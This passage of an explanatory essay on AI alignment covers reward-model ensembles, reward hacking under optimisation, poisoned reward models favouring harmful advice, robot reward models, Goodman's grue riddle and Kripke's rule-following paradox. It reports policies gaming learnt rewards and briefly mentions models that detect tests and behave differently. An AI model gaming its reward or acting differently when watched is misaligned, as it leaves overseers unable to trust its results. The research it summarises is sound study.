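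They then combined the models into ensembles of five. With the largest models, they picked the best of 64 summaries and measured how often a still larger reward model scored it above a summary from the original policy. Summaries picked by a single model won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for one with different pretraining seeds. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement rarely did much better than taking the mean score, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

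Ensembles helped more under strong optimisation. In one set of experiments on the assistant task with the smallest reward models, halving the penalty for leaving the original policy reduced the score given by the larger reward model from 1.03 to −0.35 when training used a single reward model. With an ensemble of reward models pretrained from different seeds, the score fell only from 1.75 to 1.22. The larger model had learnt from the same comparisons and could make some of the same errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model as a judge. Its judgements also favoured the ensembles, but showed more cases in which further optimisation made the outputs worse.

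Some errors remained because every member of the ensemble made them. In the comparison data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies were lists, but after training roughly half of the replies were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong.

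In the comparison data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. A network can fit this pattern by raising its score steadily with length, and then gives a very high score to a summary much longer than any it was trained on. If all five networks extend the trend in the same way, their agreement looks like confidence. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimisation can take the policy.

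Suppose each reward model's error has a shared part and an independent part, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single model's typical error is 1.41. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.10, but averaging a million reduces it only to about 1, because the shared part remains. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with n unbiased reward models, the policy's expected true reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n, but notes that models fine-tuned from one base model may have correlated errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement between models doesn't reveal the shared error either, since it measures only the part that differs between them.

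Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average score that four language models from four developers gave its solutions to school maths problems. The policy's accuracy improved at first, but fell with further training while the average score kept rising.

### Newer reward models

Today's reward models usually start from much larger language models than T5, and developers train some of them on millions of comparisons, but the choice of starting model still matters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores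 to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". Across 54 prompts and ten leading reward models, those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Roughly 100,000 comparisons mostly removed it, but a gap remained between each of these models and one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Raters who compare full answers seldom reveal whether they value freedom above love, which may be why so much of the base model's bias remains. The experiment scored single words and didn't train any policies, so it doesn't show how much the bias would change a finished assistant.

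*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for changes in wording that make each of four reward models reverse its own rankings. It starts with pairs of answers that the reward model ranks correctly. Another language model then replaces the words that most affect the scores with near-synonyms, and repeats this until the ranking flips. A second method adds a phrase to each answer, such as a warning that the better answer may be misleading and an assurance that the worse one is safe.

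Both methods produced reversals in all four models. The paper tested only cases where the ranking had flipped, so its results show that such inputs exist but not how common they are. The added phrases are weaker evidence than the rewordings, because a rater might reasonably mark down an answer that includes a warning about itself. In one model, a small correction trained on the network's internal features restored 81% of the rankings flipped by added phrases but only 21% of those flipped by rewording. The paper did not optimise a policy against these models, though an optimiser searches for high scores in much the same way.

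Puri and Prakash reported in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026) that a few wrong preferences in one area can spread to others. They further trained two leading open reward models, which had learnt from 26 million comparisons, on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or money. In each pair, the label favoured plausible but harmful advice. They then tested the models on 799 pairs from eight areas, written by a different language model from the one that wrote the training pairs.

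Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never scored the harmful answer higher. After training on medical pairs, it did so in 86.0% of the pairs from the seven other areas, and after training on financial pairs, in 97.3%. The medical version scored the harmful answer higher in every home safety pair, but in only 55% of the relationship pairs. A control model, trained on 1,000 medical pairs to favour the politer of two sound answers, scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the test pairs.

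A standard test would have given little warning. On RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the best of several answers, the altered models scored 78.5% and 79.0%, down from 83.8%. Both still scored higher than the unaltered version of the other reward model.

The deliberately wrong labels in this experiment did not determine how far the error should spread. A reward that favours harmful advice only in medicine fits the 1,000 medical pairs as well as one that favours it everywhere, and it fits the millions of earlier comparisons better. The network learnt something closer to the broader rule, though not a general preference for harm. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 fell by 7 to 11 points without reversing. Puri and Prakash ran most configurations only once and used pairs written by language models. They did not train a policy on the altered rewards, so any effect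 on an assistant is still a prediction.

Accuracy tests also miss the size of the difference between scores, because they measure only which answer scores higher. After politeness training, the control model still usually ranked sound answers above harmful ones, but the average difference between their scores shrank from 37 to 3. A policy trained with a fixed penalty responds to the size of that difference as well as the ranking, so two reward models with the same rankings can produce quite different policies.

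### Current models under optimisation

Several recent studies do train policies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that the gap between learnt and true reward still grows with optimisation, across training methods and model sizes. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trains a policy using rewards from a model that scores each step of a mathematical argument. The learnt reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded about 4%. Rewording the policy's solutions without changing their meaning removed about 43% of the gain in reward, so much of the gain came from style.

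Benchmarks are a poor guide to which reward models will work well when optimised. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 was associated with worse language models after training. Accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy was a better guide, especially when the measure accounted for how harmful each error would be.

Divergence is easier to see in robotics, because a simulator can record what actually happened. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three recent reward models that score videos of robots. On simple tasks such as picking up an object, the models ranked 72–77% of pairs as human evaluators did. On tasks that used tools, agreement fell to 52–62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one video, a robot poured some nuts outside a plate, and two of the models kept raising the video's score. Tian and colleagues attribute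 these errors to a scarcity of recorded failures, which are expensive to collect and often thrown away by researchers.

The most detailed evidence comes from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*. They told a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers and trained its policy on the scores of Robometer, a current reward model. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the true outcome raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

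Robometer seemed accurate before optimisation. Given a random success and a random failure from the original policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, hardly better than chance. Most failures were attempts that made little progress and were easy to recognise, so the average was high despite this problem.

When optimisation is weak, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for all paths. Multiplying a path's probability by exp(r/β) is then nearly the same as multiplying it by 1 + r/β, so the share of outcomes with average reward m changes by a factor of about 1 + (m − M)/β, where M is the average for all paths. Wrong-drawer paths averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all paths 0.32, so both types increased even though Robometer rated successes slightly higher. Wrong-drawer paths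 could increase without any new behaviour, since the original policy already opened the wrong drawer about one time in seven.

Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training. In a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube, they predicted that errors would increase in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, the rate at which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two such errors disappeared. The rule held in all nine of their studies, including seven where they had made the prediction in advance.

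The effect also appeared on a real robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after training on Robometer and in 10% after training on the true outcome. Luo and colleagues fixed the problem in simulation. After each attempt, they moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored those with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no extra reward, and wrong-drawer failures stayed close to their original level.

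The check needs only a few hundred attempts by the untrained policy, but someone has to decide which failures to count. Luo and colleagues looked for attempts on the wrong drawer because earlier work had found that another reward model gave high scores to actions on the wrong object. If the robot had opened the right drawer but broken it, they would probably have counted the attempt as a success.

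## What makes a learner choose one fit over another, and when does the choice carry over?

Every emerald on record has been green, so people expect the next one to be green too. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green and examined before some future date, such as 1 January 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald on record is therefore grue as well as green, and the record seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, an emerald first examined in 2030 will be blue.

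A reward model can be grue-like too. One that matches the raters' preferences until 2030 and then reverses its scores fits every comparison they make before 2030.

Goodman argued that "grue" seems contrived, with a date in its definition, only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. To someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" would seem contrived, since it means grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the two vocabularies are symmetrical in both grammar and meaning, so no test of grammar or meaning can identify which words are fit for making predictions.

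Counting assumptions doesn't help either. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) points out that we can rewrite any theory as one short formula. For instance, the two laws A = B and C = D become Ξ = 0 if Ξ stands for (A − B)² + (C − D)². The same rewriting shortens a grue-like theory. Scorzato adds that no solution to the riddle is widely accepted after 70 years.

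### A cat classifier and a red pixel

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a machine-learning version of the riddle. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and in every training image the top-left pixel happens to be red. The network may have learnt the plain rule, which answers "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs, or a reversing rule, which gives the same answers when the pixel is red and the opposite answers when it isn't. Both rules get every training image right, and a neural network can represent them about equally easily.

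Nobody seriously expects a real network to fail like this, but ordinary learning theory doesn't explain why it wouldn't. The theory relies on training data to eliminate inaccurate rules. A rule that gets 5% of images wrong has only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of getting all 200 images in a random sample right. So if the learner considers a limited enough range of rules, any rule that fits a large sample is probably accurate on more images from the same source. But the reversing rule makes no mistakes on images from that source, so no amount of training data will eliminate it.

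The theory extends to situations that are rare in training. Suppose 1% of the training images have a yellow pixel, all the new images do, and the two sets are otherwise alike. Aaronson and colleagues prove a bound under which roughly 100 times as many examples are enough. If none of the training images has a yellow pixel, the bound gives no guarantee. Domain adaptation, an older approach, bounds the error based on how well the candidate rules can separate the training images from the new ones. Here a rule that checks one pixel separates them perfectly, so this approach gives no useful bound either.

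### Why no learner does without a bias

Something other than the data has to favour the plain rule. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show by counting that this is true of all learning. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them send 0 to any given number in the range, so a learner that considers them all equally likely has learnt nothing about where 0 goes.

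No-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible functions, no method of prediction does better than chance on inputs it hasn't seen. Nearly all of those functions are patternless, and we have no reason to expect them in practice, so learning can still work. But a learner succeeds only if its inductive bias suits the problem.

In the example, most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But another function also fits:

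f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

The added term is zero at 4, 8 and 11. If the arithmetic wraps round at 19, as hours wrap round at 12, then f₂(0) = 9.

f₁ and f₂ each belong to a family of 361 functions, so family size alone is no reason to prefer f₁. Its family is the straight lines in this arithmetic. The family that also allows squares and cubes has 130,321 functions, so a line is less likely to fit by luck. But the same argument supports f₂, whose family is the cubics that begin x³ − 4x². That family looks rigged to us, though Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the situation is formally symmetrical. Choosing a small family protects a learner from lucky fits, but the learner still has to choose one that contains something close to the truth.

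Past experience can't supply the first bias. A learner might prefer straight lines because they worked on earlier problems, but this assumes that the next problem will resemble the earlier ones, and the same counting argument applies to that assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from numbers to numbers. Every day brings a new number, and the creatures that give the wrong answer die. The survivors of tests on 4, 8 and 11 all answered those three correctly, but if every function was equally common at the start, only 1 in 19 of them will survive the fourth day's test. Real evolution started with a useful bias, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

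### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues propose a bias towards sparse rules, which depend on only a few of the available features. In their model of Goodman's riddle, a stone has two features, the time and whether it is an emerald or a sapphire. The rule that emeralds are green and sapphires blue depends only on the kind of stone. The grue version also depends on the time, so a learner limited to one feature can't choose it.

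Their theorem generalises this. Suppose that each example has n features, that the true rule uses at most k of them, and that the learner considers only rules that use at most k. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of training examples needed is about

(d + k log n) / ε.

Here ε is the error rate we are willing to accept, such as 0.01 for 1%. The number d is an upper limit on the VC dimension of the rules once we fix which k features they use. VC dimension measures how flexible the rules are, as the largest number of examples they can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer yes when a number lies between some a and b can label two different numbers in all four ways. Their VC dimension is only 2, because they can't accept the smallest and largest of three numbers while rejecting the middle one.

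The term k log n is there because the learner doesn't know which features matter. For a fixed k, increasing the number of features n from a thousand to a million only doubles the term.

With this many examples, it is very likely that every candidate rule that fits them all has an error of at most ε on new data from the training distribution. The same bound holds on any other distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by the true rule or the learnt rule, even if all the other features change completely.

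The proof is short. Whether the true rule and the learnt rule disagree about an example depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and in the new setting, the two rules disagree equally often in both. The ordinary theory limits how often they disagree in training, so the same limit applies in the new setting.

Matching only on the features the true rule uses is not enough. Suppose the true rule is f = x₁ and the learnt rule is h = x₁ XOR x₂, which equals 1 when exactly one input is 1. In the cat example, x₁ is 1 for a dog and x₂ is 1 for a yellow pixel.

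| x₁ | x₂ | Seen in training? | f | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 |

If x₂ is always 1 in the new setting, h is always wrong, even if cats and dogs are exactly as common as before. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because h uses x₂ and the distribution of x₂ has changed. If k is 2, the learner may end up with either f or h. It can rely on f wherever x₁ is distributed as in training, but on h only where x₂ also stays at 0. Setting k to 1 excludes h, but the learner has to know in advance that one feature is enough.

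Sparsity can also favour the wrong rule. Suppose again that the ink in the skin-lesion photographs marks every cancer and nothing else. If the presence of ink is one feature and a reliable diagnosis from appearance takes several, a learner that prefers the sparsest rule will choose ink. That rule would fail at the new clinic if ink no longer marked the cancers, even with the same shares of cancers and inked lesions as in the training data. This is why the theorem requires a match on combinations of features and not just on each feature separately. A developer can't check this condition without knowing which features the true rule uses.

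### Who chooses the features?

The theorem takes the features as given. Aaronson and colleagues start from the idea that we always perceive the world through distinguished features, such as sights and sounds. But the coordinates in a dataset can be arbitrary, and the first layer of a neural network often mixes them. A rule that depended on one original feature may then depend on hundreds of the new features.

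A second version of the theorem deals with this by counting directions, which are weighted sums of the features, instead of individual features. A rule counts as simple if it depends on only k directions, whatever the weights. The training and test distributions have to match only on the directions that the true rule or the learnt rule uses, so rotating the coordinates makes no difference.

Searching over all possible weights takes more data. For a broad class of rules, including classifiers built from common neural networks, the bound grows in proportion to n instead of log n. With 10 directions and 1,000 features, the k log n term in the original bound is about 70, while the kn term that replaces it is 10,000. Aaronson and colleagues also show that the form of the rule needs some limit. If every rule applies the same square wave to a single weighted sum, varying the weights alone is enough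 to label arbitrarily many examples in every possible way.

This version answers only part of Goodman's challenge. Someone who sorts stones into grue and bleen has the same training labels as we do, because until 2030 every green stone is grue and every blue one is bleen. For that person, the rule that emeralds are grue uses one feature, and the rule that they are green also needs the time. Switching between the two vocabularies reverses the labels in 2030, which no rotation or other linear mixing of the features can do. The theorem explains why "green" carries over for a learner that already sorts stones by green and blue, but not why a learner should sort them that way.

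Measurement may offer a reason to prefer green to grue, since a camera can detect green without a clock but would need one to detect grue. Scorzato proposes judging a theory's complexity only in formulations whose basic quantities people can measure directly, with a central value and an unbroken range of error. If an examiner looks at a green stone around midnight on the chosen date without knowing whether midnight has passed, the colour reading is still a single narrow range, but described in terms of grue and bleen it becomes two separate possibilities. This is a better reason than the length of a definition, though part of the dispute then becomes which measurements count as direct.

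### Short programs and what a learner already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues defend a much broader bias, Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could predict the data and gives shorter programs more weight, much like the simplicity prior that Armstrong and Mindermann found insufficient for separating a planner from a reward. It averages the programs' predictions by weight and reduces the weight of programs that predict badly.

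If a program starts with weight w, the average assigns every sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the program assigns it. The loss for a sequence is the negative logarithm of its assigned probability, so the average's total loss exceeds the program's by at most log(1/w). For a weight of one in a million, this limit is about 20 bits, however long the sequence is.

Suppose the program for "grue" is 20 bits longer than the one for "green", because it has to specify the date and the switch. The odds are then about a million to one in favour of green, and examining emeralds before 2030 doesn't change them. If the emeralds first examined after that turn out to be blue, the learner incurs about 20 bits of log loss and then starts to predict blue. It can only correct itself this way if it sees the outcomes, so a classifier that gets no feedback on images with a yellow pixel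 could make the same mistake forever.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Goodman's problem arises again. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up on an absolute measure of simplicity and instead measuring how accessible a program is from the learner's "information vantage point", which includes everything the learner can already look up. The text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but a computer with internet access can fetch it with a short command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its title.

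They prove that, from this vantage point, a rival predictor can beat Solomonoff induction by at most the amount of extra information its code contains about the data, up to a constant. A program that already contained next year's share prices would do far better, but nobody has the information needed to write it.

This guarantee is very different from the sparsity theorem, in which Aaronson and colleagues guarantee accurate predictions if the true rule is sparse and the relevant features keep their distribution. Ebtekar and colleagues assume nothing about the data, but guarantee only that no realistic alternative would do much better. No computer can run their method exactly, because that would require solving the halting problem. What it recommends also depends on who uses it. A community whose records and tools all used "grue" might find that the grue program was shorter.

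### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution also relies on what the learner already has. He called a word entrenched if people have often used it, or another word that applies to the same things, to make predictions. When two hypotheses have the same record of success, the one with the better entrenched word overrides the other. "Green" beats "grue" because people have made many predictions with it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this describes how we choose our words but does not ultimately justify the choice.

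Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, notes that entrenchment might be just an accident of history. W. V. Quine tried to show that it isn't by arguing that people notice the similarity of green things because noticing it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. But until 2030, an animal that responded to grue things would have done just as well. Evolution can explain why we have this bias, but Quine's argument faces the same difficulty as any other appeal to past success.

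Entrenchment in human language may also be a poor guide to what a neural network will do. Buckner discusses 2019 experiments in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on images altered to fool other networks. These networks still classified ordinary photographs well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help predict the label, although people can't see them. A network can therefore fit the same photographs as a person while relying on features that no human language has a word for.

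### Which fit does training find?

Aaronson and colleagues tested sparsity on US census data. They trained a simple model to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000 a year, then applied it to Texans. They controlled how many of the 711 columns the model used by changing a penalty during training. The accuracies below give equal weight to people on either side of the income threshold.

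| Columns used (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The last four models were almost equally accurate in California, but their accuracy in Texas differed by up to 9.5 percentage points. The sparsest model did worse than most because it left out useful information. Some columns stood for categories that occurred only in California, so they were zero for every Texan, and a model that relied on them had a problem similar to the red pixel. Sparser models were more accurate in Texas over much of the range, but the experiment doesn't test the theorem's condition, because nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

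The bias of language models is less clear. Ebtekar and colleagues point to researchers who trained networks only on sequences produced by random programs and found that the networks generalised well to unseen inputs. The counting argument implies that the training data can't fully explain this, since they don't determine the answers for unseen inputs. The architecture and the training method must have contributed a suitable bias.

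This bias doesn't always lead to the sparsest rule. In the sums that Wen and colleagues gave to OLMo3-32B, counting upwards depends only on a sum's position in the list, while addition depends on the numbers in it. A learner that preferred fewer features would always count, but the model switched back and forth between counting and adding during training. Both rules are easy for a language model that has read many sums and lists, so a small change in its weights may be enough to switch it from one to the other.

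Puri and Prakash trained reward models to favour harmful medical advice, and the models came closer to the sparser rule, which ignores the topic and favours harmful advice everywhere. A preference for fewer features would have made the damage worse here by spreading a medical error to money and home safety. If the training data had included some correctly labelled pairs from those areas, the broader rule would have fit the data less well, and the choice between rules would have depended less on the models' inductive bias.

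## Does any finite specification settle the intended behaviour?

A developer who doesn't want a model's inductive bias to determine which rule it follows can write the intended rule down. Alice, for example, could tell her robot to keep off the grass where it can. Unlike any list of demonstrations, that sentence applies to every yard the robot will ever cross. But it is also finite, and the robot has to apply it to things Alice never thought about. It leaves unclear, for instance, whether the robot should go around artificial turf.

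A general argument concludes that no specification settles questions like this. It has three premises:

1. A specification contains a finite number of words, examples or comparisons.
2. More than one rule for an unlimited range of cases agrees with it.
3. Nothing else selects the rule that its author intended.

Several rules fit any finite list of examples. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar problem for general instructions such as "add the two numbers", which seem to cover every pair of numbers. As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises his argument, if following an instruction means interpreting it, that interpretation can itself be interpreted in different ways. If we explain "add" as "put the two piles together and count them", we then have to explain "count". *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes his statement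 of the paradox: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because we can make every course of action fit the rule.

Most of the dispute is about whether anything else selects the intended rule. The answer depends partly on what "settle" means.

### Text, evidence and fact

In the weakest sense, Alice's instruction to "keep off the grass" leaves unsettled whether the robot may cross artificial turf, because the text alone doesn't logically entail an answer. Almost any instruction leaves questions open in this way, which usually does little harm because people rely on much more than deduction to understand each other. Alice can also add a sentence about turf.

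Alice may instead have had a rule in mind that covers turf, but the robot's evidence doesn't show which one. She may want to protect living plants, in which case the robot can cross the turf, or to avoid wheel marks on anything green, in which case it can't. She knows which she meant, so the robot can find out by asking her.

The most radical possibility is that there is no fact about which rule Alice meant. She may never have thought about turf, and perhaps nothing in her mind or habits favours either answer. If the robot asked, her reply would then be a new decision.

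Even if a text doesn't entail an answer, it takes a separate argument to show that its author meant nothing in particular. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave such an argument.

### Plus and quus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument of Kripke's 1982 book, *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

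x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum Jones has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. For example, 55 + 55 is 110 either way. Most adults have added numbers above 57, but the sceptic can move the point where quus departs from addition to just beyond the largest number a person has added. The sceptic can also give quus-like interpretations to the words of any general rule Jones says she learnt.

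Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about Jones should make it false, and the sceptic asks her to name it. The sceptic grants her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour. If she can't find anything that makes addition the function she meant, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. The same reasoning applies to what she means now, and to every other word.

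The theorems about identifying rewards assume that the demonstrator or rater has a true reward, R*, and concern whether a given kind of data would reveal it. In the two-state world, the demonstrator had either reward f or reward f′, and watching what happened after the fault was enough to tell which. Kripke's sceptic, by contrast, denies that there is any R* to find. On this view, even an observer who knew everything about the demonstrator could not identify it. A theorem about ambiguous data therefore can't establish the sceptic's conclusion, and the theorems would all still hold if the sceptic were refuted.

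Goodman's "grue" problem also casts no doubt on whether there are facts, since an emerald first examined in 2030 will have some colour whatever we predicted. A few philosophers think Kripke's challenge is closer to Goodman's problem than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Kripke's challenge as one about facts, but notes that Hannah Ginsborg defended reading it as a challenge about knowledge in 2024 and that Alexander Miller replied.

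### What could make it addition?

The most discussed reply appeals to Jones's dispositions. She meant addition because, if anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125.

The sceptic has three objections to the view that Jones's dispositions determine what she means. Some numbers are too long for any human brain to take in, so Jones has no disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. People also make systematic mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means a strange function for which 28 is correct, and he has made no mistake. Finally, what Jones means is supposed to determine what she should say, but her dispositions determine only what she would say.

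Simon Blackburn answered the point about long numbers by comparing people to glasses. A glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian objected that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing it, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. She could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but this doesn't mean she has the potential to become world champion.

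Jared Warren's 2020 version tries to deal with mistakes by counting only Jones's stable dispositions in normal conditions, when she is sober, rested and clear-headed. The sceptic replies that if Jones meant quus, answering 125 would be a mistake, and she would keep making it when sober. To rule this out, the description of normal conditions would have to include that she means addition, which is what Warren set out to explain.

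The problem of mistakes matters to someone building a robot because, as with Nora's snooze button, the same behaviour can be a faulty attempt to follow one rule or a perfect attempt to follow another. The problem of numbers too long for a human brain hardly matters to them.

Simplicity seems to favour addition, which needs no special clause about 57. The sceptic can answer that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, and that nobody has yet said what the fact is. Crispin Wright adds that Jones doesn't work out what she means by looking for the simplest explanation of her past answers; she just knows that 125 is right. These are reasonable objections to simplicity as an account of meaning, but they matter much less for a learner that assumes Alice meant something and tries to infer what, which is how the previous section used simplicity.

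David Lewis made a similar preference part of what meaning is. On his view, a word refers to the most natural of the things that fit the way people use it, and quaddition is less natural than addition because it joins two unlike cases. That gives Jones a fact to cite. But Boghossian sees no single notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties, such as electric charge, and mathematical functions. It is also unclear how Jones could be an authority on what she means if her meaning depends on which categories in the world are natural. And people often intend unnatural categories. Alice may say "grass" when she wants the robot to avoid lawns, flower beds and her neighbour's new turf, and the most natural meaning of the word would then be wrong.

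Other philosophers treat the fact that someone means addition as basic, so that we can't explain it in terms of behaviour, brain states or anything else. Kripke called this desperate, because it leaves the supposed state mysterious. It also doesn't explain how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many sums and has no quus-like interpretation. Colin McGinn replied that the sceptic has assumed that facts about meaning must reduce to other facts. On his view, the sceptic has shown that reductive explanations fail, but we may not need one. Even if McGinn is right, this is little help to a robot, which still needs some way to detect what Alice meant.

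Kripke's response, on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to give up on finding a fact about Jones alone and look at what her community does. Other people say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and if her mistakes aren't bizarre. Saying this is useful because it helps people decide whose arithmetic to trust. But the community needs a rule for when to say it, and the sceptic can ask what makes it that rule rather than another, since the community's record of approving and correcting people is finite too.

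Finally, Wittgenstein suggested that following a rule need not involve interpreting it. A driver who sees a red light stops without first choosing among its possible meanings. John McDowell argues that the paradox depends on the mistaken idea that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before it can fit some actions and not others. Without that idea, the chain of interpretations never starts. Miller adds that training in a practice enables people to apply a rule directly. The sceptic can still ask what makes the trained response correct, rather than just what Jones happens to do. McDowell thinks this question comes from the same confusion, while his critics think it restates the original problem.

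None of these replies has won general acceptance. In *Kripkenstein's Monster*, Lawson (2025) says that the conclusion "obviously" can't be right, since people do mean things when they speak, but that the paradox is still unsolved.

A developer doesn't have to wait for philosophers to answer the sceptic, though. If nobody ever means anything, then nobody has ever intended any behaviour, and no specification can fall short of what its author intended. So anyone who complains that a specification does fall short has already rejected the sceptic's conclusion. A more modest version of the claim still holds, which is that some intentions have gaps. For example, there may be no fact about what Alice wants done about turf, even if there is a fact about what Jones means by "plus".

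### The argument applied to machines

*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that any rule we give a machine has an unspecifiable number of interpretations. It warns that a highly advanced machine may find interpretations that are valid but that we wouldn't approve of. If "valid" means only that the rule's wording doesn't exclude an interpretation, the machine may know that we meant something else. In that case, a longer rule won't help much, because the problem is what the machine pursues.

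Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues more broadly against fixed specifications, whether reward functions, written principles or learnt preferences. The argument combines three problems. Facts about behaviour don't establish what ought to happen. Human values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin argued, so no single scale can represent them. And a powerful AI system changes the world, so concepts fixed in advance stop fitting the world it operates in. Each problem has partial workarounds, but Spizzirri argues that they undermine one another. For instance, keeping several objectives separate instead of adding them up doesn't help if the system's own operation changes what the objectives mean.

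One of Spizzirri's examples is an assistant that must get a user's consent before doing anything important. When the developers write this rule, consent means explicit approval. Later the assistant builds such a close relationship with its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Spizzirri says the concept of consent has split into two concepts that the original specification doesn't distinguish.

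But most of us recognise at once that approval obtained by manipulation isn't what the developers wanted. This suggests that their intention already covered the case and that their test for it was poor. If so, the example shows a gap between the test and the intention, which someone could close by asking the developers. It doesn't show that the intention was incomplete.

A specification can rule out the bad options and leave the rest open, so the point about incommensurable values also doesn't fully support Spizzirri's conclusion. Spizzirri argues that a system must eventually pick one action, and that it can't claim to be aligned if the choice is arbitrary. But someone who can't rank two careers doesn't betray their values by choosing either.

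Spizzirri cites evidence that models acting as agents pursue misaligned objectives much more often than ordinary evaluations suggest. Their specifications might be flawed, or training might have failed to make the models follow them.

Spizzirri objects only to specifications that have stopped updating, and accepts that even these are often adequate for bounded tools under outside supervision. The paper describes the clash between workarounds as a pattern among known methods and doesn't claim to prove that no workaround could succeed. As an alternative, Spizzirri proposes a system whose values keep developing through interaction. But at any moment such a system has finite data and a finite procedure for revising itself, and something has to distinguish an improvement from a corruption. Spizzirri leaves open the empirical question of whether anyone can build such a system.

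Testing a finished model doesn't remove the ambiguity. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a model can detect signs of being tested, good behaviour in a finite set of tests shows only that it belongs to a class of models that behave alike in those tests.

### Testing language models for quus

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, use Kripke's argument to criticise benchmarks. A model that does well on a finite set of examples may not have learnt the rule behind them, and adding test examples still leaves a finite set. Barman et al. therefore test whether models can state a rule and then keep applying it as the cases get harder.

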